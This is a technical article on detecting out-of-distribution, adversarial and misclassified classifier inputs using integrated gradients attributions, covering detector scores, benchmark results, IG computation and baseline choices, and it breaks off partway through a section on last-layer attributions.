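# Detecting out-of-distribution and untrustworthy classifier inputs with integrated gradients attributions

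## The problem: confident answers to inputs the classifier should not be trusted on

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of deciding whether an input to a trained classifier comes from the same source as the training data. Inputs from that source are in-distribution (ID), and all others are out-of-distribution (OOD). The task exists because an ordinary classifier assigns every input to one of the classes it learned. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a food classifier that receives a selfie. The classifier should reject the picture, but without a detector it names a dish.

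Most remedies compute a warning score from the classifier's confidence or its internal activations. Fewer methods use attributions, which measure how much each part of the input contributed to the answer, and flag inputs whose attributions form an unusual pattern. Integrated gradients is a common way to compute attributions. It averages gradients along a straight line from a blank reference input to the actual one.

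### From input to confident answer

An image classifier takes in pixels, a text classifier takes in tokens, and a classifier for tables takes in column values. "Input component" covers all three. Layer by layer the network turns the components into other numbers, and the activations of the last hidden layer, often several hundred or a few thousand of them, are the features. A final linear layer multiplies the features by a matrix of weights and adds a constant for each class. The results are the logits, one score per class, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

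p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

where z_k is the logit of class k and K is the number of classes. The classifier answers with the most probable class, and that class's probability is the usual measure of confidence.

Softmax exponentiates the logits, so modest changes in them can change the confidence sharply. Logits of 5, 2 and 1 give the top class 94%, and doubling all three gives it 99.7%. Softmax also ignores the overall level of the logits. The triples (10, 4, 2) and (4, −2, −4) produce identical probabilities, although every logit is six points lower in the second. The probabilities must add up to 100% over the known classes, so softmax cannot assign any probability to "none of these". *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) reports that a classifier of handwritten digits had an average confidence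 of 91% on random noise.

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a large family of networks assigns high confidence to inputs far from the data. These networks are built from ReLU units, which pass positive values through and set negative ones to zero. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and inside each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. If an input is multiplied by an ever larger number, it eventually enters one region and stays there, because the regions are convex and finite in number. From then on, the gap between the largest logit and each of the others grows in proportion to the scaling, so the softmax probability of the top class tends to 1. The proof requires only mild conditions, which an ordinary trained network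 meets almost everywhere.

The theorem does not directly cover real images, because pixel values have a maximum. Networks are still overconfident on unfamiliar images, though the effect is less extreme. A network that Hein and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, had a mean confidence of 95% on CIFAR-10 test images and 80% on photographs of house numbers. Rescaling the logits afterwards does not remove the problem. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that adding an extra class to the network removes it, but this means altering the classifier, which the people deploying it often cannot do.

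### Three kinds of untrustworthy input

An input is untrustworthy if nobody should rely on the classifier's answer to it. There are three kinds. Out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, in most benchmarks, show objects from classes the network never learned, so every possible answer is wrong. Adversarial inputs are ordinary inputs that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that the classifier's decision flips. Misclassified in-distribution (ID) inputs come from the same source as the training data and belong to a known class, but the network still gets them wrong.

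The boundaries between these kinds of input are partly a matter of convention. Yang and colleagues distinguish semantic shift, where new classes appear, from covariate shift, where the classes stay the same but the inputs look different. They classify adversarial examples as covariate shift, while OOD detection usually means detecting semantic shift.

### Scores, thresholds and two measures of success

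A post-hoc detector does not change the trained classifier. It computes a score S(x) for each input x, by convention higher for inputs that resemble the training data, and accepts x if S(x) is at least some threshold. The builder sets the threshold on ID validation data, usually so that the detector accepts 95% of those inputs. This step needs no OOD examples, which helps because the builder doesn't know in advance what OOD inputs the classifier will receive.

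The two most common metrics in the literature are AUROC and FPR95. AUROC is the probability that a random OOD input gets a more suspicious score than a random ID input, with ties counting half, as defined in *Attraction-Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wang and Xiao, 2026). A score that ignores its input gets an AUROC of 50%. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector wrongly accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better.

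Suppose there are twenty ID inputs and five OOD inputs. Eighteen of the ID inputs score above 0.90, one scores 0.70 and one scores 0.40. The OOD inputs score 0.80, 0.75, 0.60, 0.50 and 0.30.

- **AUROC.** There are 20 × 5 = 100 pairs. The eighteen high-scoring ID inputs beat all five OOD inputs, which makes 90 correctly ordered pairs. The ID input at 0.70 beats three OOD inputs and the one at 0.40 beats one. AUROC is 94%.
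- **FPR95.** To accept nineteen of the twenty ID inputs, the threshold must sit at 0.70. Two of the five OOD inputs, at 0.80 and 0.75, clear it. FPR95 is 40%.

So a detector that orders 94% of pairs correctly can still accept two in five OOD inputs. FPR95 also depends heavily on the few worst-scoring ID inputs. If the ID input at 0.70 had scored 0.78, FPR95 would have fallen to 20%, while AUROC would have risen by only one point. Neither metric reflects how rare OOD inputs are. If one input in a thousand is OOD, a threshold that rejects 5% of ID inputs produces about fifty false alarms per thousand inputs and at most one correct alarm.

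A confidence-based detector can still work when the classifier is highly confident on OOD inputs, as long as the classifier is usually more confident on in-distribution inputs. The digit classifier that was 91% confident on noise was even more confident on most digits, and Hendrycks and Gimpel could separate noise from digits by confidence alone with an AUROC of 90%.

### The scores that attributions have to beat

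**Maximum softmax probability (MSP)** uses the classifier's confidence as a score. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed it as a baseline for detecting both misclassified and OOD inputs. It requires only the forward pass.

The **energy score** keeps the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards. It is log(exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)), roughly the largest logit, so the triples (10, 4, 2) and (4, −2, −4) score about 10 and 4. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) shows a CIFAR-10 image and a house number with softmax confidences of 1.0 and 0.99 but energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11.

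**Mahalanobis distance** measures how far a new input's features lie from the nearest class mean, giving more weight to directions in which the training features vary little. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee et al., 2018) computes it from the mean feature vector of each class and one covariance matrix shared by all classes.

**Nearest-neighbour distance (KNN)** does not assume that each class's features follow a Gaussian distribution. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) scale every feature vector to length one and measure the distance from the new input to its k-th nearest training example, with k = 50 for CIFAR-10.

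On one CIFAR-10 network and five OOD datasets, Sun and colleagues report an average FPR95 of 57.67% for MSP, 38.02% for energy, 37.94% for Mahalanobis distance and 29.15% for KNN. Results can vary widely between datasets; Mahalanobis distance wrongly accepted 6% of the images in one and 83.5% in another. The size of an improvement can also depend on the measure. When Liu and colleagues switched from MSP to energy on CIFAR-10, average FPR95 fell by 18 points and AUROC rose by one point.

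### Why one detector does not catch everything

In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) ran 21 post-hoc detectors on 56 ResNet-50 networks that were all trained on ImageNet (1,000 classes) and differ only in training method. Besides the usual OOD test, they measured how well each score separates correctly classified ID images from misclassified ones. The table gives AUROC for MSP, KNN and GRAM, which uses activation statistics from many layers.

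| Score | Correct ID vs misclassified ID | Correct ID vs OOD | Misclassified ID vs OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.75% | 90.72% | 67.70% |
| KNN | 63.15% | 89.13% | 83.96% |
| GRAM | 50.03% | 89.67% | 89.66% |

The three scores perform almost equally at telling OOD images from correctly classified ones, but on misclassified images GRAM is at chance while MSP does well. This is probably because they measure different things. When a network mistakes a wolf for a husky, the image's features tend to lie in a well-populated region between two known classes, so its neighbours are close and a distance score does not flag it. But the network splits its probability between the two classes, so MSP falls. Flagging the wolf is correct if the goal is to catch every untrustworthy input, but it counts as an error on an OOD benchmark because the wolf is an ID image. A builder therefore has to decide which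 inputs the detector should catch before comparing scores.

Confidence does not reveal adversarial inputs. On the CIFAR-10 network of Hein and colleagues, it separated adversarial images from clean ones with an AUROC of 3.4%, far below chance, because the adversarial images almost always received higher confidence. Feature distances can do much better. Lee and colleagues noted that earlier work seldom tested OOD and adversarial inputs together. Their detector combined Mahalanobis distances from many layers, with weights fitted on validation examples. On a CIFAR-10 network, it caught 95.8% of the images from one strong attack while accepting 95% of normal ones.

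### How well post-hoc detectors do now

Benchmarks divide OOD inputs into near-OOD, which closely resemble the training data, and far-OOD, which do not. Park, Jung and colleagues (2026) point out in *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* that OpenOOD, the standard benchmark suite, applies this division inconsistently. It sorts datasets by content when the training data is CIFAR, but by how hard they are to detect when it is ImageNet. Near-OOD inputs are therefore harder to detect on ImageNet partly because of how the datasets were sorted.

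The most recent broad measurement is in *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026), which applied 21 post-hoc detectors to a strong ImageNet classifier and reported the best result on each dataset. On datasets usually counted as far-OOD, FPR95 was 1.2% for plant photographs from iNaturalist, 5.8% for OpenImage-O and 21.2% for Textures. On the near-OOD datasets NINCO and SSB-hard, it was 16.9% and 33.1%. Some of the error on Textures and SSB-hard arises because these older datasets include pictures that do show ImageNet objects, and accepting those counts as an error. But choosing the best of 21 detectors after seeing the results biases all these figures downward.

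Rozumnyi and colleagues built a much harder dataset from 655 ImageNet validation images in which experts found none of the thousand classes. One image, labeled "electric ray", shows a Denison barb, a small fish. The best detector on the same classifier wrongly accepted 65.0% of the images. The figure was 80.2% on an ordinary ResNet-50 and still 64.4% on a network with 6.7 billion parameters. The best detector was usually a form of Mahalanobis distance on rescaled features.

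No detector is best in every setting. Krumpl and colleagues attribute 34% of the variation in AUROC to the category of OOD data and another 21% to the pairing of detector and training recipe. The best detector also depends on the classifier's architecture. In *DAVIS*, Hassan, Ngo and colleagues (2026) averaged FPR95, where lower is better, over five far-OOD datasets. MSP did better than energy on the transformer Swin-B (61% against 78%), but worse on the convolutional network ConvNeXt-B (78% against 50%).

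New methods often bring small gains. Park and colleagues report an average improvement of 1.63% in AUROC and 2.30% in FPR95 over earlier detectors. Hassan and colleagues achieved a larger gain on Swin-B, cutting the FPR95 of KNN from 69% to 37%. They did this by adding the spread of the activations to the usual features, which many networks obtain by averaging each activation map over all positions in the image. The average alone can therefore leave out information that a detector could use.

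### Unusual reasons for a confident answer

Attributions might supply some of the information that confidence lacks. Suppose a bird classifier labels both an albatross and an aircraft "albatross" with 99% confidence. The attributions might be concentrated on the beak and wing edges for the albatross but scattered across the sky for the aircraft. If that scattered pattern is rare among ID images that the network classifies as albatrosses, it is a reason to flag the input despite the high confidence. This is a hypothesis, and an obvious reason to doubt it is that the attributions come from the same network weights as the mistaken answer.

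The builder of such a detector must first choose an attribution method, which network output to attribute, and whether to compute attributions for input components or hidden units. An image yields one attribution per input component, but a threshold applies to a single number, so the builder must also choose how to turn the attributions into a score. One option is to summarise them, for instance by how concentrated they are on a few components. Another is to fit a density model that gives low values to unusual patterns.

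Wang and Xiao prove that a new score that reverses the order of even one pair of inputs will do worse than the old score for some choice of ID and OOD data. We therefore can't show by a general argument that attributions help. The builder has to test whether they catch inputs that confidence and features miss on the same classifier.

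## Computing integrated gradients for use in a detector

A gradient measures how much a network's output would change if one input component changed slightly. It can miss a large contribution when the output has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) shows this with a one-ReLU network, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays at 1. The gradient at x = 2 is therefore zero, although the whole output depends on x. Integrated gradients (IG) avoids this by averaging the gradient over every point between a baseline and the input.

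### The formula and its axioms

For an input x, a baseline x′ and a chosen output F, the attribution of component i is

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x_i dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, so the integral is the average gradient along the straight line between them. For a ReLU network, this averages the gradients in the linear regions that the line crosses, weighted by the length of the line in each region.

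Sundararajan and colleagues built the method to satisfy these axioms:

- **Sensitivity.** If the input and the baseline differ in a single component and have different outputs, that component gets a nonzero attribution. A component that the function does not depend on gets zero.
- **Implementation invariance.** Two networks that compute the same function get the same attributions, whatever their weights.
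- **Linearity.** If a network is a weighted sum of two others, so are its attributions.
- **Symmetry.** Two components that play interchangeable roles, and have equal values in the input and in the baseline, get equal attributions.
- **Completeness.** The attributions add up to F(x) − F(x′).

By completeness, the attributions for a logit should sum to the logit at the input minus the logit at the baseline, so the builder can check the numerical computation by comparing the two values. If the baseline is fixed, its logit is a constant, and a detector that only sums the signed attributions recovers the input's logit up to that constant.

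Many methods average gradients along some path from baseline to input, and Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only single path that preserves symmetry. Methods that average over several paths can also preserve it, but may give different attributions. For F = min(x1, x2), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), IG attributes the whole output of 1 to x1. The Shapley–Shubik method, which switches the components on one at a time in every possible order and averages the results, attributes one half to each component. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) adds that every uniqueness proof for IG fixes the class of permitted methods in advance. None of the axioms concerns OOD inputs, so they are no evidence that IG separates OOD from ID inputs better than another method would.

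### A worked example

Let F(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), with input (2, 1) and baseline (0, 0). The output is 2 at the input and 0 at the baseline. A point on the line between them is (2α, α), where F equals ReLU(3α − 1). Until α reaches 1/3 the output is zero and so are both gradients. After that both gradients are 1. The average gradient is therefore 2/3 for each component:

IG_1 = 2 × 2/3 = 4/3

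IG_2 = 1 × 2/3 = 2/3

They add up to 2, as completeness requires.

For a real network nobody can solve the integral by hand, so a program approximates it by averaging the gradient at m points. With four steps, using the right-hand end of each, the points are α = 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The gradients there are 0, 1, 1 and 1, with a mean of 0.75, so the attributions are 1.5 and 0.75 and their sum is 2.25. Two forward passes give the correct sum, 2, so we can detect the error from the gap of 0.25 without knowing the exact attributions. Ten steps reduce the gap to 0.1, and a hundred reduce it to 0.01.

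With one step, at α = 1, the result is (2, 1), which sums to 3. When the baseline is zero, this one-step version of IG is an older method called gradient times input. It matches exact IG for a ReLU network without additive constants, because the gradient then stays the same along the line from zero to the input. In the example, the constant −1 makes the two differ.

In *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) explain why these methods multiply the gradient by the input. Their example is a model that predicts future capital as 1.05 times one investment plus 10 times another. The gradients, 1.05 and 10, give the effect of investing slightly more in each. But if someone puts 1,000 into the first and 10 into the second, the investments contribute 1,050 and 100. The gradient and the attribution rank the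 two investments in opposite orders, and both rankings are correct because the gradient measures the effect of a small change while the attribution measures the contribution to the total.

### How many steps

*A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that the completeness gap equals the numerical error of the integral, summed over all components. Errors of opposite sign can cancel in that sum. For F = x1² − x2², input (1, 1) and a zero baseline, the exact attributions are 1 and −1. A single step gives 2 and −2, twice the exact values, but the gap is still zero.

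The completeness error can be small before the ranking of components has settled, so a second check is to compare the top-ranked components with those from a much finer computation. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) did this for 16,384 paths through a network's layers. The completeness error was below 1% of the output difference even at 8 steps, the smallest number used. The overlap between the top-ranked paths at 64 steps and those at 512 steps exceeded 0.9 on the vast majority of images.

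The number of steps needed varies widely between networks. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum of the attributions within 5% of the difference between the network's outputs at the input and the baseline, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) used 128 for AlexNet, an early image classifier. In *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025), about 500 steps were enough for the language models Falcon, Llama and Mistral, but Qwen needed more, so the paper used 1,000 for it.

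The placement of the steps also affects accuracy. *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* (2024) derives an approximate error bound equal to half the sum, over all steps, of the squared step length times the gradient's rate of change. Doubling the number of equal steps roughly halves the bound, and placing more steps where the gradient changes quickly lowers it further. The practical gain from uneven steps may be small, however. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) introduced them for its own variant of IG and found that they made little difference to ordinary IG.

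A detector may also separate OOD from ID inputs by their numerical error if OOD inputs have larger errors at a given number of steps. The builder should record the completeness gap for every input and confirm that AUROC does not fall when the number of steps doubles.

### Flat stretches of the path

Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) found in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* that the part of the path where the output has levelled off (saturation) often dominates the result, even though averaging along the path should reduce its influence. They split each path where the logit had completed 90% of its rise and computed IG separately for the two parts. The table gives averages over 2,500 ImageNet images.

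| Network | α at the split | Size of flat-part attributions relative to rising part |
|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.28 | 2.5 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.38 | 1.8 |
| VGG-19 | 0.49 | 1.7 |

By completeness, the attributions from the flat part sum to only a tenth of the total change in the logit. Individual attributions can still be large because positive and negative values cancel. For example, +5 and −4.8 sum to 0.2. The two parts also do not highlight the same pixels. On Inception-v3, the cosine similarity between their attribution maps was 0.26, where 1 means the same pattern. The complete attribution map was more similar to the flat part's map (0.88) than to the rising part's (0.63).

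Attributions from the flat part of the path were also less faithful than those from the rising part. Miglani and colleagues removed the top-ranked pixels in one test and the bottom-ranked pixels in another, and measured the area between the two output curves. A larger area means a better ranking. On Inception-v3, the area was 0.28 for the rising part, 0.16 for the flat part and 0.25 for the full path.

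A detector that uses absolute attributions may mostly be measuring noise from the flat stretch of the path. That noise might still differ between ID and OOD inputs, but then an alarm would not mean that the network had relied on unusual pixels. The builder can test which part of the path is useful for detection by storing the attributions from the flat stretch and from the rest of the path separately. This needs almost no extra computation, because both come from the same gradients.

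### Which output to explain

A deployed detector has no true label for its input, so it must compute attributions for the predicted class. Miglani and colleagues used the labelled class, which suits a study of attributions but not a detection benchmark. If a benchmark used true labels for ID images and predicted classes for OOD images, the two groups' attributions would differ for a reason unrelated to the inputs.

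The builder must then choose between the logit, the probability and the log-probability of that class. Write p for the probability of the predicted class c, and z_k and p_k for the logit and probability of class k. The gradients are related by

∂p/∂x_i = p × (∂z_c/∂x_i − Σ_k p_k ∂z_k/∂x_i)

The log-probability has the same gradient without the leading factor p.

| Output | Total attribution | Likely effect on a detector |
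|---|---|---|
| Logit | No fixed upper limit | Keeps the overall level of the logits; ignores evidence for other classes; counts flat stretches in full |
| Probability | At most 1 | Almost the same total for all confident inputs with the same near-zero baseline score |
| Log-probability | log p(x) − log p(x′) | Gives much weight to the start of the path; a rise from 0.001 to 0.01 counts as much as one from 0.1 to 1 |

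If only the predicted class's logit changes, the gradient of the probability is p(1 − p) times the gradient of the logit. Miglani and colleagues point out that this factor shrinks the contribution of flat stretches of the path where p is close to 1. The factor is about 0.01 at p = 0.99, but if the network levels off at p = 0.6, it is 0.24, and much more of the noise remains. Attributions for the probability may therefore look different on doubtful inputs simply because the confidence is lower, and a detector could measure confidence directly.

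Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, used their own variant of IG to compare attributions of the logit with attributions of the probability. They scored the attributions with DiffID, which is higher when revealing the top-ranked pixels restores the class score quickly and deleting them lowers it quickly. Switching from probability to logit lowered DiffID in all nine combinations of dataset and classifier, by an average of 0.129 from a mean of 0.405. This favours the probability for explaining the classifier, but DiffID doesn't measure detection, so both are worth trying in a detector.

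### The baseline

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a near-zero class score and no signal of its own, such as a black image or, for text, a zero embedding vector. In image code, the builder should check whether an array of zeros represents a black image, because it represents a grey one if the program first subtracts the mean colour from every image.

IG multiplies each component's path-averaged gradient by x_i − x′_i, so a component that equals its baseline value gets zero attribution. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) gives the example of a patient with a blood sugar level of 0, which would be fatal. With a zero baseline, IG attributes none of the predicted risk to blood sugar. Similarly, with a black baseline, IG attributes nothing to the black parts of a killer whale. A detector could then flag dark images because their attributions are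 small, even when the network uses the dark pixels normally.

The common alternatives have different weaknesses.

- A **mean** baseline may describe something that never occurs. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) raises this problem for physical systems, whose average state may lie where the system never goes. A table's average row can be just as unreal.
- A **blurred** copy of the input favours fine detail, because smooth areas barely change when blurred. It also gives every input its own baseline, so differences in attributions partly reflect differences between baselines.
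- **Random noise** hides whichever pixels happen to match it, and the builder must average over several draws.
- **Many training examples** serve as baselines in expected gradients, which averages the attributions over them. This removes the dependence on one colour. The total becomes F(x) minus the average output over the training examples.

The choice of baseline can greatly change the quality of plain IG. On 500 ImageNet images and a ResNet-18, Kim and colleagues measured a DiffID of 0.156 with a zero baseline, 0.272 with a mean image and 0.304 with a blurred copy. With all of these baselines, the path also passes through unfamiliar inputs, such as a dim photograph halfway between a black image and a photograph, or a double exposure halfway between two photographs. IG therefore depends on how the network responds to OOD inputs even when x is ID.

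In *Multiscale Feature Attribution for Outliers*, Shen and Melchior (2023) tested attributions on a galaxy spectrum already known to be anomalous. They used a model trained to estimate how probable a spectrum is, and asked which parts of this one made it improbable. A calibration error had distorted its entire blue end, and some emission lines had two peaks instead of the usual one.

They judged a baseline of zeros unsuitable, and used other galaxies' spectra as baselines for the methods that average over many. They shifted these spectra to the outlier's redshift so that the spectral lines matched up. Expected gradients gave the least noisy result of the methods compared. The gradient-based methods, including IG, found the double peaks but largely missed the calibration error. A method that inserted segments of the outlier, in several widths, into normal spectra found both. This is only one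 spectrum, and the explained output was a log-probability of the data rather than a class score, but the result is a warning that IG can overlook an obvious anomaly when it is spread over many components.

### Input layer or hidden layer, signed or absolute

The formula also applies to a hidden layer, with the layer's activations in place of x and the rest of the network as F. Hidden-layer attributions are easier to store and model because there are fewer of them. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values, whereas the last hidden layer of a ResNet-50 has 2,048. In the usual classifier, each logit is a linear function of the last hidden layer, so the gradient is constant and a single step gives the exact attributions. Each feature's attribution is its weight times the difference between its value and its baseline.

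A hidden layer has no obvious baseline. Apollo Research's *Interpretability*, a post on using IG inside networks, considers zero and the dataset mean and finds neither fully satisfactory. A layer's mean activation usually differs from the activation the network computes from the previous layer's mean, so attributions across successive layers do not add up consistently.

The sign of an attribution also carries information, since negative attributions mark evidence against the class. When Sundararajan and colleagues explained a network that grades eye disease, the edges of lesions got positive attributions and the interiors negative ones. Ancona and colleagues object to taking absolute values because it removes this distinction. But signed values can cancel when added. Attributions of (3, −1) and (2, 0) both sum to 2, while their absolute values sum to 4 and 2. The order of operations therefore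 matters when combining the three colour channels of a pixel. Values of +3, −3 and 0 give 0 if the program adds first and 6 if it takes absolute values first. A builder can postpone the choice between signed and absolute values by keeping the positive and negative parts as two separate maps.

### Variants of integrated gradients

Many variants change the path. Guided IG moves first along the components with the smallest gradients, Blur IG goes from a blurred image to a sharp one, and the spectral method of Kim and colleagues introduces broad structure before fine detail. Others keep the straight path but divide each step's increase in output among the components differently. *IDGI* (2023), for instance, divides it in proportion to the squared gradients.

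Another variant goes further in this direction. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, address the problem that imperceptible changes to an input can alter its attribution map without changing the prediction. Their method, ERIG, gives component i a share of each step's increase equal to

w_i = exp(g_i²/τ) / Σ_j exp(g_j²/τ)

where g_i is the gradient and the temperature τ is usually 3. A high temperature makes the shares nearly equal, which limits the influence of isolated gradient spikes.

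In the hand-worked example, the two gradients are always equal, so ERIG assigns 1 to each component, where IG assigned 4/3 and 2/3. If the input also had a third component that the function ignored, ERIG would give it about 0.53 of the total of 2, which would violate the sensitivity axiom. The shares at each step add up to one, so ERIG's attributions sum to the correct total even with far too few steps. The completeness gap therefore no longer tests convergence, which can only be checked by comparing the result with one computed using more steps. An advantage of ERIG over IG is that it can give a nonzero attribution to pixels that match the baseline.

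Myana and colleagues report that ERIG's maps are much more stable than IG's under small input changes. On ResNet101, the largest change in the map was about 8,000 times smaller with ERIG than with IG. Much of this difference comes from the scale of the numbers, because ERIG spreads a fixed total over all the pixels. On the one stability measure that corrects for scale, ERIG improved on IG by a factor of about 28. ERIG's maps also overlapped better with the outlines of objects, but on faithfulness it beat the strongest competing methods by an average of only 0.44%.

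The best baseline depended on the network. Replacing the black baseline with uniform noise cut ERIG's overlap with objects by 31% on the transformer EVA-02, but on ResNet101 uniform noise gave the best overlap of the twelve baselines tested. The choice of integrated gradients variant also changes how concentrated the attribution is. On ResNet101 the Gini coefficient, which is higher when fewer pixels hold most of the attribution, was 0.70 for IG, 0.75 for ERIG and 0.83 for IDGI. Changing the variant therefore requires refitting the detector and its threshold.

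### What it costs

MSP and the energy score each need one forward pass. IG needs one forward pass to find the predicted class, then one forward and one backward pass for each step, so 200 steps require 201 forward and 200 backward passes. It also needs the output at the baseline, which the program can store if the baseline is fixed. If a backward pass takes twice as much compute as a forward pass, IG takes about 600 times as much compute as MSP.

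Myana and colleagues timed several variants with ResNet101 on an A100 graphics processor. The last column multiplies their figures by 200.

| Method | Time per step | Time for 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| IG | 1.6 ms | 0.3 s |
| IDGI | 1.9 ms | 0.4 s |
| ERIG | 2.0 ms | 0.4 s |
| Blur IG | 9.4 ms | 1.9 s |
| Guided IG | 31.7 ms | 6.3 s |

Guided IG is slow because each point on its path depends on the one before, so the processor can't evaluate the points in parallel. Plain IG takes 0.3 seconds per input, so a million inputs would take about 83 hours on one processor.

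Using several baselines multiplies the computation. *XU-RS* (2026), a study of language models, used 128 training examples as baselines. The final calculation used 512 steps for 123 of them and 2,048 for the other five, a total of 73,216 gradient evaluations. Expected gradients can avoid running every step for every baseline by pairing each sampled baseline with one random point on its path, but it converges more slowly than IG with a single baseline.

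DeepLIFT approximates IG with only one backward pass by replacing the gradient at each nonlinear unit with the average slope between baseline and input. Ancona and colleagues found it close to IG in most cases, especially on simple networks, but it failed on recurrent networks that multiply activations. Attention layers also multiply activations, so the approximation needs checking on a transformer.

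### Signs of a bad computation

Before fitting a detector, the builder can look for three warning signs on a few hundred ID inputs.

- **The sums do not match.** If the attributions miss F(x) − F(x′) by more than a few percent, the usual remedy is more steps. If the gap doesn't shrink, the program may be explaining a different class or output from the one it uses in the check. When F(x) and F(x′) are nearly equal, a percentage is misleading, and the size of the output is a better yardstick.
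- **The scores change rank with the baseline.** The builder can compute the detector's score with two reasonable baselines, such as black and the mean image, and compare the order of the inputs. If the most suspicious inputs under one baseline look ordinary under the other, the score depends more on the baseline than on the classifier.
- **The maps merely trace the input.** Multiplying by x − x′ can imprint the image on its own attribution map, so a map with crisp outlines is not necessarily a good one. One test is to repeat the computation on a network with random weights. If the maps hardly change, they probably contain little about what the classifier learned. The test is not conclusive: *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* describes a modified set of handwritten digits on which a network with over 99% accuracy and a random one produced similar maps, because scattered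 noise pixels encoded the label and both maps highlighted them.

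## What attributions can tell a detector that features cannot

Once training has ended, a program needs only the input and the fixed network to compute attributions. Two inputs with different attributions must therefore already differ as inputs. The data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, makes this precise. If x is the input, a(x) its attributions and Y the label "ID" or "OOD", then

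I(a(x); Y) ≤ I(x; Y)

where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. Attributions therefore can't help an ideal detector that already sees the raw input. But nobody has an ideal detector, and most post-hoc detectors see only the features or the logits. Attributions can help these in two ways. They may hold information that the features have lost, or they may put existing information into a form that a simple detector can use.

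### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, illustrate the second possibility with an intercepted message. In theory, the encrypted text holds as much information about the sender's plans as the plain text, because unlimited computation would decrypt it. In practice, only the plain text is useful to a reader. They define the information in X about Y that a family V of models can use as

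I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average log loss that any model in V can reach given X, and H_V(Y) is the lowest without X. If V contains every possible model, the difference H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X) equals mutual information, and processing X can't increase it. With a smaller V, processing X can increase the difference. *Data Checklist* (2024) gives the everyday example of text, which is easier to learn from as embeddings than as short word sequences.

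Whether attributions help depends on the detector. They might improve a distance score but add nothing to a large network that takes the same activations as input.

### What the features lose

Nothing in a classifier's training requires it to learn differences that don't help separate its own classes. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a ResNet-18 on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The dogs' features largely overlapped with the cats', and Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of only 53.7%.

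Li and colleagues also estimated how much any feature-based detector could achieve, by training a linear classifier on the features of both ID and OOD images. Even with features from the largest network, trained on internet-scale data, this classifier fell more than five points short of a perfect AUROC on a hard ImageNet test. They call the shortfall irreducible, but they measured it only for a linear classifier, and a more flexible model might separate the images better using the same features.

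The loss can be worse when all the training data comes from one domain, such as satellite images. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, prove that under idealised training the features then keep no information about the domain, because it is the same for every training image and so does not help to predict the class. The table gives FPR95 for two of their ResNet-50 classifiers on images from other domains. The last column is for KNN applied to the features of DINOv2, a general-purpose network that they did not train further.

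| Training data | MSP | Mahalanobis | KNN | KNN on DINOv2 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colon tissue | 53.0% | 12.5% | 13.2% | 0.0% |
| Food | 63.7% | 52.1% | 62.7% | 0.6% |

The images contained enough information to separate the domains. The colon classifier's features retained much of it, although its confidence did not reflect this. The food classifier did much worse, but Yang and colleagues caution that they did not measure the information directly, so the detectors may have used the features badly.

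Features can also lose the differences between inputs of the same class. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) describes neural collapse, in which the features of all training examples in a class converge to one vector late in training. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) reports that OOD detection gets worse when a training penalty pulls features together in this way. Attributions computed at the input or an early layer may help detection most in such networks, though neither paper tests this.

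Attributions can recover only some of the information that features lose. If a network ignores an input component, the sensitivity axiom gives that component zero attribution whatever its value. Yang and colleagues imagine a classifier that ignores colour and so labels Barney, a purple cartoon character, as a dinosaur. If colour were a separate input component, its attribution would be zero for Barney and for every real dinosaur. But networks also lose information when they add components together, and attributions can recover some of it because they keep the terms of the sum separate.

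### The last hidden layer: only the weighting is new

Because each logit is linear in the features, its gradient is constant, and IG with a zero baseline multiplies each feature h_j by its weight w_cj for the predicted class c:

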